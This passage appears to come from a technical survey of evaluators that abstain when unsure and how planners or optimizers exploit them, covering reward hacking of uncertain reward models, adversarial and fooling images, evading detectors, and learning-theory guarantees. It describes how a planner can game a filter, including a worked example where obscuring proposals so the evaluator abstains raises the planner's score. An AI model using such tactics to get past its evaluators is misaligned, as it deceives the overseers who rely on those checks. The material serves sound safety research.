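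The experiment's setup helped the agent considerably. The simulated annotators' ratings were noisiest at the traps, where one annotator's errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.2. The noise effectively marked the traps, and the agent couldn't change it because it depended only on the square. Singha also assumes that the amount of doubt about a reward limits the size of its error, which rules out confident mistakes.

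Singha's ablation, which removed parts of the method, is more informative. On a 6-by-6 grid, an ordinary learner made about 16 trap visits per episode. Discounting rewards by ensemble disagreement alone, without the annotators, cut this to about 4, a reduction of about 75% that doesn't depend on the planted signal. Agents that measured their uncertainty but didn't use it to discount rewards still made 13–15 visits.

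The discounting agent also seems to have achieved little, and avoiding traps is much easier for an agent that isn't reaching the goal. On the larger grid, its 2.7 trap visits per episode would have earned about 11 points, and it could have lost at most 8 by moving. If it had also usually reached the goal, its average reward would have been at least 13, but it was 1.2.

The formula also makes a bad action look better as doubt increases, because dividing a negative estimated value by a larger number brings the score closer to zero. Refusing doubtful actions outright would avoid this, provided the system has a safe default.

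### The same verifier in selection and training

A planner can be a search process or a model trained to produce outputs that the evaluator accepts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the study that flipped a perfect checker's verdicts at random, tested the same faulty checkers with both kinds of planner. It measured how much of the improvement from a perfect checker remained when a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the faulty verdicts, and when best-of-32 used them to choose an output. The training column gives the results of two runs.

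| Checker | Gain kept by best-of-32 | Gain kept by training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Checks only the format | Under 1% | 30% and 16% |

Random flips did much less damage in training than in best-of-32 selection. With 10% of verdicts flipped, a correct answer earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favors correct answers. Each update also averages over many answers, which cancels much of the noise. Best-of-32 picks only one answer per question, and it can pick a wrong one because of a single flipped verdict.

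Averaging doesn't help with the checker that looks only at the format, because its errors follow a pattern. The model learned to satisfy it 97% of the time but answered only 23–26% of questions correctly, compared with 44% after training on the perfect checker. Training's advantage over selection therefore depends on errors being random, and an evaluator's errors on unusual options probably aren't random. The evidence is also limited to one small model and very few runs, with only one for the perfect checker.

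### Abstaining from training updates

A verifier that is sometimes wrong can abstain when in doubt, so that its doubtful verdicts don't influence training. In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system that accepts a proposed update, appeals to a second verifier, or abstains. It accepts an appealed update only if the second verifier agrees with enough confidence. They aimed to keep the share of accepted updates that push the model in the wrong direction below 8%. Before training, the system tests a fixed list of acceptance rules on labelled data and, from those certified to meet this limit, picks the one with the highest guaranteed coverage. If no rule is certified, the system abstains on every update.

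They trained an 800-million-parameter model on GSM8K, with these results.

| Method | Updates accepted | Harmful share | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Accept at random | 41% | 9.6% | 69.8% |
| Uncertified threshold | 38% | 12.4% | 72.7% |
| Certified threshold, no appeals | 32% | 7.5% | 73.2% |
| Certified threshold with appeals | 41% | 7.0% | 74.1% |
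| Second verifier on every update | 74% | 6.7% | 73.5% |

Abstention helped because of which updates it removed, since removing the same number at random didn't help. When the evaluator abstained on scores below the uncertified threshold, which was set without labels, a larger share of the accepted updates were harmful than when every update was accepted. The model trained with this threshold still became more accurate, which suggests that the share of harmful updates captures only part of what matters in training.

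Much of the benefit came from additional evidence. Consulting the second verifier about every update slightly lowered the harmful share and almost doubled coverage, but raised total cost by 38% instead of 16%. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also found that consulting a stronger judge where the first evaluator is unsure works better than consulting it equally often at random.

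Hu and colleagues' certificate didn't carry over well to a different set of word problems, where it let through harmful updates at a rate of 10.7%. Recalibrating on the new problems lowered the rate to 7.4%. The model also changes as it trains, so they renewed the certificate during training. Renewing it every time the system generated new training answers gave 75.3% accuracy with 1.47 times the baseline compute, and renewing it less often gave 74.9% with 1.25 times.

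To loosen its threshold later, a system needs labels for rejected outputs as well as accepted ones, so the controller in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) runs its verifier even when it abstains. If it checked only the outputs it acted on, its guarantee would remain valid, but it could never certify a more permissive threshold, because it would have no labels for the extra outputs that threshold would accept. Checking a random tenth of the outputs would also work, but the expected delay could be up to ten times as long.

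The effect of abstaining also differs between systems. When Hu and colleagues' system abstains, the model doesn't learn from that answer. When evidence is missing or ambiguous, *VICT* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, drops only its own correction and still applies the ordinary update, so abstaining is safe only if the ordinary update is safe.

### Conditions for abstention to hold

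Abstention worked best when the outputs the evaluator scored highest were still good. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model must stay reliable on the outputs that optimization selects, and fitting existing labels doesn't ensure this. The probe on Qwen3.5-4B stayed reliable for the best of 32, but its error rate on single traces couldn't have shown this, whereas recalibrating on selected outputs would have. For weaker evaluators, recalibration kept the guarantee valid by making the system refuse nearly everything, which is safe but leaves the planner with almost nothing to use.

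It also helped that the optimizers had little or no influence over the uncertainty signal. Yu and colleagues' model was never exposed to the penalty, and Singha's agent couldn't change how noisy the ratings were. Hu and colleagues' training comes closer to pitting the model against the verifier, since the model learns from whatever the verifier accepts, but they kept renewing the certificate as the model changed.

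The difference between fixed and adaptive search also appears in the theory. Afrin and Shihab consider a search that picks the candidate with the highest average score from an ensemble. Suppose that the error in this average has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Then the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

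for $K$ candidates. This limit grows slowly. It is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 candidates and only twice that for a million. The same limit applies to a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only if the errors still meet these conditions at every step, given everything the search has already found. A planner that learns which kinds of options the evaluator overrates, and then proposes more of them, violates that requirement.

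## Does search exploit the boundary where the evaluator starts to abstain?

A planner usually ends up at the abstention boundary, the line between options the evaluator accepts and those it abstains on. This often does little harm, and a designer who expects it can prepare for it. But search may also end well away from the boundary, at an option the evaluator wrongly accepts with near certainty. Such options are more dangerous because a stricter evaluator may still accept them.

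### Options at the edge

Suppose that a planner designs a sweet drink, that the drink has to be tea, and that the payoff grows with the amount of sugar. The chance that a cup with $x$ grams of sugar still counts as tea is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(x-50)/5}}.$$

An unsweetened cup is almost certainly tea, a cup with 50 g of sugar has an even chance of being tea, and one with 80 g is almost certainly syrup. If the evaluator accepts a drink only when $p(x)$ is at least 0.99, the planner picks 27.0 g of sugar. If the threshold is 0.999, it picks 15.5 g. Both amounts are exactly at the boundary of what the evaluator accepts, because only the evaluator keeps the planner from adding more sugar.

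People behave in much the same way. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wanted a task for their machine-learning contest that ordinary programming couldn't solve. They expected that if they picked an easier task and just required entrants to use machine learning, the best entries would "cluster at the edge" of whatever definition of machine learning they chose.

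If the evaluator's probabilities are right, the drink at the edge has a 1% chance of not being tea, and a longer search can't raise the planner's error rate above that, because the evaluator's estimate already takes the sugar into account. If test drinks were spread evenly over the accepted range, only 0.19% of them would not be tea, so a certificate based on that average would understate the planner's error rate about fivefold.

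The boundary becomes a problem when the evaluator's errors are concentrated there. Suppose it assigns a drink an even chance of being tea at 50 g, but the true chance is lower. The table shows the chance that a drink isn't tea.

| True even-chance point | Average accepted drink, 0.99 threshold | Planner's choice, 0.99 threshold | Planner's choice, 0.999 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 0.19% | 1% | 0.1% |
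| 40 g | 1.3% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 30 g | 8.1% | 36% | 5.2% |

A stricter threshold helps in every row because it removes the worst of the accepted drinks. The designer also knows to look for errors at about 27 g of sugar, and can have such drinks made and ask people whether they are tea.

An evaluator's boundary can also fall roughly where people hesitate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a network trained to resist small changes to photographs of birds and bicycles. When researchers altered photographs until they lay near the network's decision boundary, the bicycles gained obvious bird features and the birds gained bicycle features. An evaluator that abstained near such a boundary would abstain on pictures that most people would also find odd.

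### Confident mistakes away from the edge

Now suppose the payoff depends on sweetness instead of sugar. The planner can leave out the sugar and dissolve a huge amount of artificial sweetener. If the evaluator measures only sugar, it gives this syrup a 99.995% chance of being tea, which is higher than it gives any cup with sugar in it. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 would make the evaluator refuse real tea with more than about a teaspoon of sugar, but it would still accept the syrup.

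The tea evaluator goes wrong because it ignores everything except sugar. Image classifiers use every pixel but make similar mistakes. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) attributes this partly to the way most classifiers divide up the whole space of possible images. The region they assign to lions may be far larger than the part that pictures of lions occupy, so an image deep inside it can be classified as a lion with very high confidence without looking like one.

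Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result about ReLU networks, a very common type. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger number $\alpha$. Eventually it enters a region that it never leaves, where the score for category $k$ is

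$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k,$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The network exponentiates these scores to get probabilities, so the odds of category $k$ against category $j$ are

$$e^{\alpha(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j)}.$$

For the category with the steepest score, these odds grow exponentially with $\alpha$, and the network's confidence in that category approaches 100%. This happens for almost every $x$, as long as no two categories have the same $v$ in any region. The evaluator that judged burritos by freshness had the same problem in one dimension, because its log odds rose linearly without limit.

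Hein and colleagues conclude that neither rejecting low-confidence inputs nor rescaling the probabilities will catch these cases. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but networks can still be very confident about images unlike any they trained on.

Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each score depends on how close the input is to stored training examples. Far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the categories become equally probable, so an evaluator of this type would abstain. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra category to a ReLU network can have a similar effect, because the extra category eventually dominates as an input moves away from the data. But a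 planner might find an input that the evaluator misclassifies before moving that far.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on images of random noise. These networks could still be highly confident about images close to the noise. It worked better to search around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and train the network to have low confidence there. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated kinds of photographs, with little change in accuracy on the original task.

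### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues showed that a search can easily find images that a network classifies confidently but wrongly. They repeatedly altered images and kept the ones the network classified most confidently. Most of the results were unrecognizable, though they had hoped otherwise. With a network trained on handwritten digits, the search soon found patterns that looked nothing like digits but were classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

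AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool with patterns that looked like static. The search reached 99% confidence in only 45 categories, and the median confidence across all categories was 22%. When the researchers switched to a generator that produced regular patterns, the median rose to 88%, about the same as for real photographs, and many unrecognizable images scored at least 99.99%. A threshold strict enough to exclude those images would also have excluded most real photographs.

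The images often contained a feature distinctive of the category, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Many repeated that feature, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The search had exaggerated the distinctive features without producing the rest of the object.

Averaging the confidence of three different networks helped only partly, since the search still reached 90% average confidence in 231 of the 1,000 categories. Adding fooling images to the training data as a separate category made no difference for handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds. For AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures from the same kind of generator in the new category. It had apparently learned to recognize the generator's style, so a planner that produced images in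 another style might still have fooled it.

### Detecting the mistakes

The confident mistakes can be close to the data. Tiny changes to a photograph, often too small for people to notice, can make a network misclassify it. Researchers call these altered photographs adversarial examples.

Confidence is a poor guide to which images someone has altered in this way. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), networks gave a randomly drawn unaltered image more confidence than a randomly drawn attacked one 37% of the time for the smallest changes, 10.5% for changes twice as large and 2.3% for changes four times as large. A useless signal would score 50%. With the largest changes, the attacked images nearly always got more confidence, so a stricter threshold would have removed the unaltered images first. Checking whether the network's decision survived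 slight changes to the image worked much better, at 83%, 80% and 73%. An attacker who also tried to keep the decision stable rarely managed both, but the researchers tested only one such attack.

Better signals often fail once the attacker accounts for them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them. Attacks designed for each detector defeated all ten. Five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

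A planner behind a filter resembles the attacker who knows about the detector, because it keeps only options that pass. It may be less efficient, since it learns only whether each option passed, while Carlini and Wagner could use the detector's inner workings. But unlike their attack, it doesn't have to stay close to a real photograph.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the task of detecting adversarial examples can be turned into the task of classifying them correctly, which many people had assumed was harder. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly and, for any change up to size $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or abstains. We can then build a classifier that never abstains and is right for any change up to size $\epsilon/2$.

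1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one for any image that the detector labels, and copy the label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within $\epsilon/2$ of the input and the detector labels it. The label is always right, because every image in the search is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

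The search in step 2 would take far too long in practice, but researchers can still use the theorem to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One paper reported 75% accuracy for changes of up to 2.9 units. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45 units, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. When researchers had proved robustness mathematically, the figures were close to what the theorem predicts, with 37% for a detector and 39% for a classifier that faced changes half as large.

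The theorem doesn't rule out a reliable evaluator that abstains very often. Tramèr counts an abstention on an unaltered image as a failure, so a detector that abstained on 90% of unaltered images would imply only that a classifier exists that is right about 10% of the time, which would be unsurprising. The theorem also needs a measure of distance from a known good case, and a planner's options may have no such case to measure from.

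*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that widening the region where a classifier abstains always lowers its errors on attacked inputs and raises the share of ordinary inputs on which it fails to answer correctly. But this result concerns the share of errors in a fixed population of attacked inputs. A single high-payoff mistake by the classifier can determine what a planner picks, so widening the region may not change the planner's choice.

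### Birds, bicycles and everything else

Brown and colleagues' contest came close to testing the evaluator this design needs. Each entry had to label any image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers could inspect an entry's code and submit any image, and one confident mistake on an unambiguous image was enough to break the entry. An image counted as unambiguous if at least three people all agreed that it definitely showed one of the two and not the other. An entry could abstain on any number of attack images, but it had to answer at least 80% of a separate set of ordinary images and get all of those answers right. The first entry to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

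The organizers began with a warm-up against fixed attacks. The GitHub page *unrestricted adversarial examples* lists a Google Brain entry that scored 98.8% on one test but 2.5% on the hardest, with all scores measured at 80% coverage. The contest was to begin only after someone conclusively solved the warm-up, which the page still describes as under way.

Even a winning entry might have been unsafe to use as a planner's evaluator. The rules counted a mistake only if the image clearly showed a bird or a bicycle, so an entry could have called static a bird and still won. A planner told to produce a picture of a bird could then have produced static. But the contest was also harder than the design requires, because a planner's evaluator can abstain on far more than 20% of good options and still be useful.

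Robustness has improved since then but remains limited. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers trained to resist small changes. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the most robust network classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 75.3% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, accuracy under attack ranged from about 26% to 64%.

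Those networks had to answer every time. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, let robust networks abstain and found that the ones more accurate under attack weren't reliably better at abstaining. To keep errors at 5% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, three strong networks could answer only 18%, 23% and 26% of them. Their training method, which keeps both the network's answer and its amount of evidence stable under attack, let the network answer more images at the same error rate. It also lowered a measure of errors across all thresholds by about 15% compared with the best earlier method, averaged over ordinary and attacked images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to make the wrong answers confident, so an attack that also tried to get past the threshold would probably do more damage.

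All these results concern small changes to real photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did not limit their search to such changes. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to find pictures on which two of them firmly disagreed, for example with one classifying a picture as a lion and the other as a container ship. They made 1,008 such pictures, and ten people chose between the two categories for each.

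| Whose prediction | How often it matched a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Majority of the other people | 85.0–86.8% |
| Classifier that the search targeted | 48.6–51.3% |
| Same four classifiers, on pictures aimed at others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on average | 67.3% |

The two targeted classifiers always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched each choice people made, and the four had to average 50%. But a classifier with the same boundaries as people could have matched their choices in nearly all its disagreements, and a simulated one did so about 86% of the time. None of the four came close to that, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

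The targeted classifiers did worse than the others, which suggests that many of their mistakes were specific to them and that another evaluator might catch them. A second evaluator would help only until the planner had to satisfy both, and even the 17 other classifiers agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another (81.3%). Classifiers that were more robust to small changes didn't agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues explain that robustness training controls a network's answers only near real photographs, and these pictures lay outside that region.

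Confidence was little help here too. When the researchers took it into account, two of the classifiers weakly matched people's judgments, and the other two showed no match that they could confirm. The study isn't an exact test of an evaluator for clear cases, because people had to choose one of the two categories. Ten people may agree that a picture looks more like a lion than a ship without thinking it is a clear picture of a lion.

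### Exceptional options

Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of failure. He warned on Arbital that if a system relies on conservatism to prevent disasters, the conservative rule must have no loopholes, because it will face very strong optimization. He thought the central idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but he wasn't sure.

He suggested a second test for options that have already passed the first. The system would treat an option as exceptional, and therefore not conservative, if it were the only accepted option with the special property the optimizer was seeking.

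In the number game, where the evaluator accepts all odd numbers from 3 to 19 instead of only the primes, the planner that maximizes divisors picks 15. The test blocks 15 because it is the only accepted number with four divisors. The planner then picks 9, and the test blocks it because it is the only one with three. The seven numbers left are all primes with two divisors each, so none is exceptional. In this case the test removes exactly the evaluator's mistakes, although nobody has told the system about primes.

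But a loophole that contains two similar bad options is enough to defeat the test, and a planner that can make one artificially sweetened syrup can presumably make another. If the evaluator had learned "odd numbers from 3 to 21", for example, 15 and 21 would both pass, because both have four divisors and so neither would be the only one.

The test can also block good options. With a quantity like sugar, the winner is always the only accepted drink with exactly that much, so if any gap made an option exceptional, the test would block the winner of nearly every search. The system therefore needs a threshold for how large the gap must be.

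Yudkowsky pointed out that anything the system plans is special because the system planned it. If this counts as a special property, every plan is exceptional and the system can never act. The designer could exclude properties that come from the planning itself, but the test needs to detect when an option stands out because of what the planner was looking for. Yudkowsky left this problem open. Even a working test would have to handle a planner that moves from each blocked option to the most similar one that passes.

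### What an abstention is worth to the planner

So far, the planner has gained nothing from an abstention, but it can if its score depends on the evaluator's verdict. Suppose developers give the planner 10 points for a yes and take away 5 for a no, to discourage it from wasting evaluations. An abstention gets 0, because the evaluator hasn't found anything wrong.

The planner can submit a proposal plainly or obscure the details. A plain proposal has a 30% chance of a yes, a 10% chance of an abstention and a 60% chance of a no. Obscuring the details changes these chances to 20%, 75% and 5%. The table gives the planner's average score.

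| Score for an abstention | Plain proposal | Obscured proposal | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (better than a no) | 0 | 1.75 | Obscured |
| −5 (same as a no) | −0.5 | −2 | Plain |
| −8 (worse than a no) | −0.8 | −4.25 | Plain |

If an abstention scores 0, the planner does better by making its proposals hard to judge, even though it loses a third of its acceptances. If an abstention and a no get the same score, only the chance of a yes matters, so the planner has no reason to seek ambiguity, though it still has a reason to seek mistaken yeses. If an abstention scores lower than a no, the planner will also avoid unusual proposals that might have been good.

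Developers can easily score abstention badly, because a sensible score for the evaluator is a bad one for the planner. Al Makdah and colleagues reason that abstaining is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one, and they don't penalize it on attacked inputs. Similarly, in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) penalize a classifier's abstentions only on ordinary inputs, not on those an adversary has inserted. Both rules encourage an evaluator to be careful, but a planner trained on the same score could avoid penalties by making its proposals look strange.

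An abstention can also be worth more than a no even when the two have the same official score. Suppose people review every abstention and approve one in five. The planner earns 10 points for each approval and loses 5 for each rejection, so an abstention is worth −2 on average. The obscured proposal then scores 0.25 and the plain one −0.2, so the planner again chooses the obscured one. To make an abstention no better than a no, the developers would have to deduct 8.75 points for each proposal the reviewers reject.

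## Can an evaluator abstain reliably on anything a planner might find?

An evaluator can be safe even against an adversarial planner that may submit anything, if it accepts an option only when its data rule out any other verdict. Learning theorists have proved several guarantees of this kind, but the proofs assume a lot about the concept and the labels, and they limit how often the evaluator abstains on familiar options but not on unfamiliar ones.

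### Accept only what every hypothesis accepts

Suppose a concept covers a single interval of the number line, and people have labelled 3 and 19 as positive and 1 and 28 as negative. The interval must start above 1 but no higher than 3, and end no lower than 19 but below 28. The evaluator's hypotheses are all the intervals that fit these labels, and it gives a verdict on a number only when they all agree.

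| Option | Hypotheses that contain it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | None | No |
| Between 1 and 3 | Some | Abstain |
| 3 to 19 | All | Yes |
| Between 19 and 28 | Some | Abstain |
| 28 or above | None | No |

This evaluator makes no false acceptances because the true interval fits all the labels, so it is one of the remaining hypotheses. If every remaining hypothesis contains an option, the true interval does too. Unlike a certificate from the reference distribution, this argument doesn't depend on where the option came from, so a longer search doesn't weaken it.

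El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no strategy with the same guarantee can answer more often. For example, an evaluator that accepted 20 would be wrong if the true interval ended at 19.5, which the labels don't rule out.

The evaluator can add the option to its data, labeled "no", and check whether any hypothesis still fits, without listing the hypotheses. No interval contains 3 and 19 but not 10, so 10 gets a yes.

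The method can also handle a vague concept if people label only clear cases. Every admissible way of making the concept precise then fits the labels. If the evaluator's hypotheses include all these ways, it accepts only cases that fall under the concept on every one of them, which supervaluationists define as the concept's core. But a positive label on a borderline case removes the stricter hypotheses and lets the planner go further into borderline cases.

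### The price of certainty

Unanimity becomes expensive when options have many features. Suppose each option has $d$ numerical features and the concept is a box, with a permitted range for each feature. The evaluator then accepts exactly the smallest box that contains all its positive examples. If core cases are spread evenly over the true box and the evaluator has seen $n$ of them, the expected share of core cases it accepts is

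$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d.$$

With 100 positive examples, the share falls quickly.

| Features | Share of core cases accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |

With 1,000 features, almost every new core case lies slightly outside the range of the positive examples on at least one feature. Getting 90% of new core cases inside the range on every feature would take about 19,000 positive examples.

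Boxes are a favorable case. For a finite list of $|F|$ hypotheses and $m$ labelled examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee with probability $1-\delta$ that the share of cases with a verdict, yes or no, is at least

$$1-\frac{|F|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

With a million hypotheses, guaranteeing verdicts on 99% of cases at 95% confidence takes about 69 million examples. A classifier that always answers needs about 1,700 to get its error rate below 1%, because its guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, $|F|$. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case where unanimity needs a number of examples proportional to $|F|$ itself.

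With infinitely many hypotheses, the evaluator may abstain on every new case. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, positive cases lie on one arc and negative cases on another. The arcs bulge toward each other, and a straight line separates them. The region that every line fitting the training examples puts on the positive side is a polygon with its corners at training examples. The polygon touches the positive arc only at those corners, so any new case on that arc falls outside it. More examples add corners, but the evaluator still abstains on every new case.

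The guarantee is better for less awkward data. For straight-line classifiers and data from a fixed number of normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, the upper limit on the abstention rate after $m$ examples is proportional to $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$. Ignoring constants, a million examples give a limit of about 4% in two dimensions. In three dimensions, the limit stays above 100% until about 25 trillion examples. The evaluator may abstain much less than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

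A designer can also try to limit the total number of abstentions. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies this problem for learners that must not give wrong answers, even when an adversary chooses the questions. The learner may say "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. The work was intended for learners whose own behavior affects what they encounter next, which is also true of an evaluator whose verdicts guide a planner.

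In one of their examples, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups but only 380 hypotheses about who the two people are. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner says it at most 379 times.

Other concepts are much harder, such as those that require a particular combination of values for some of $n$ yes-or-no features. Li and colleagues note that a learner that must be certain may have to abstain a number of times proportional to $2^{n/2}$, which is about a million for 40 features. If it can answer "no" when in doubt, it makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, all of them wrongly refused core cases. That suits a planner's evaluator, since a "no" and an abstention both block the option, but the evaluator can learn from wrong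 refusals only if someone notices them.

Even a slightly richer set of hypotheses can make unanimity useless. In the interval example, suppose the concept might be two separate stretches instead of one. There could now be a gap at 10 or a second stretch at 40, so the evaluator accepts only 3 and 19, the examples it has already seen. Goel and colleagues describe an alternative that answers yes whenever the nearest labelled cases on both sides are positive. It makes at most two mistakes, because each one reveals a gap or a stretch it had missed. But it would accept 10, and a planner might have a reason to choose exactly what is in the gap.

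### When the evaluator sees a whole batch

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave up certainty about each option to get a guarantee that covers many more kinds of concept. Their evaluator receives the whole batch of new, unlabeled options before it decides where to abstain. An adversary who knows the training data, the true concept and the algorithm may replace any number of ordinary options in the batch with anything else.

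Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier $h$ that gets every training label right.
2. Search for another classifier that also gets every training label right, but disagrees with $h$ on options that make up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat step 2 on the remaining options.
4. When no such classifier exists, stop and use $h$'s verdicts on whatever remains.

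Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. When the algorithm stops, the remaining mistakes make up at most a share $\epsilon$ of the batch. If they made up more, the true concept would have qualified in step 2, because it gets every training label right and disagrees with $h$ on every mistake. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it is unlikely to abstain on many new options from the same distribution.

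The size of both limits depends on the VC dimension $d$, a measure of how flexible a set of hypotheses is. It is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For single intervals it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points but not the middle one. With $n$ training examples and $n$ new options, the share of mistakes in the batch and the share of ordinary options refused are, with probability $1-\delta$, both at most

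$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

For $d=10$ and a million of each, this is about 2%. For a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, reaching 10% would take nearly nine trillion labelled examples. Neural networks often do better than such worst-case formulas predict, but a designer who counts on that has only test results to rely on.

The limit's main weakness for a planner is that it applies to the batch as a whole. It allows 20,000 mistakes in a batch of a million, and if those mistakes have the highest payoffs, the planner will choose one of them. The designer could collect the final choices from a million separate planning runs and give them to the evaluator as one batch. At most 2% of the runs would then end in a mistaken verdict, but no run could act until the batch was complete.

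The batch does help the evaluator catch a planner that keeps exploiting the same mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and made 3,000 copies of each image with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, judges each image separately and got all the copies wrong. A simple variant of Rejectron trains a second classifier to tell the new batch from the training images, then abstains on images that clearly belong to the new batch. This variant kept errors low without abstaining on many ordinary letters.

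Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention. A mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs $\alpha$. Their algorithm considers every concept that fits the training data, works out the total loss on the batch if that concept were the true one, and chooses where to abstain so that the largest of these losses is as small as possible. With probability $1-\delta$, the average loss is at most

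$$\alpha\cdot(\text{share of options the adversary changed})+\frac{2d\log_2 2n+\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $d=10$ and $n$ a million, the second term is only about 0.04%. The first term is what the system would lose by abstaining on exactly the options the adversary changed, so the algorithm does nearly as well as it would if given a list of those options. The algorithm improves on the earlier 2% partly because it doesn't separately limit how many ordinary options it abstains on.

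But when a planner supplies the whole batch, the adversary has changed every option. With $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is then about 1.04%, while a system that abstained on everything would lose exactly 1%. The theorem still implies that mistakes make up at most 1.04% of the batch, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will accept anything.

### When options arrive one at a time

Goel and colleagues dropped the requirement to see the whole batch first. Their learner judges a stream of $T$ cases, some drawn from a fixed distribution and others injected by an adversary. It is never told which are which, but it sees the correct label after each case. Its abstentions on injected cases don't count as errors.

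If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, it can do well with any set of hypotheses with finite VC dimension $d$. For each new case, it works out how much uncertainty would remain if the label were yes and if the label were no. It abstains if a lot would remain either way. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so it learns a lot from any mistake. Goel and colleagues showed that this learner makes at most about $d^2\log T$ mistakes and $6d$ abstentions on ordinary cases, however many cases the adversary injects.

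Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)},\qquad \text{expected ordinary abstentions}\le\frac{2T}{\beta},$$

where the designer chooses $\beta$. For $d=10$ and a million cases, $\beta=100$ allows up to 160 mistakes and 20,000 abstentions, while $\beta=1{,}000{,}000$ allows up to 480 mistakes and two abstentions.

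The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the total number of errors over $T$ cases can be at least proportional to $\sqrt T$, even with a VC dimension of 1. Their adversary divides the stream into about $\sqrt T$ blocks, and roughly one case in $\sqrt T$ is positive in each block. Only one block contains ordinary cases, and the learner can't tell which. Any abstention therefore has about a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of counting as an error, and a guess has a similar chance of being wrong. Whether the learner abstains or guesses, it makes about $\sqrt T$ errors in total.

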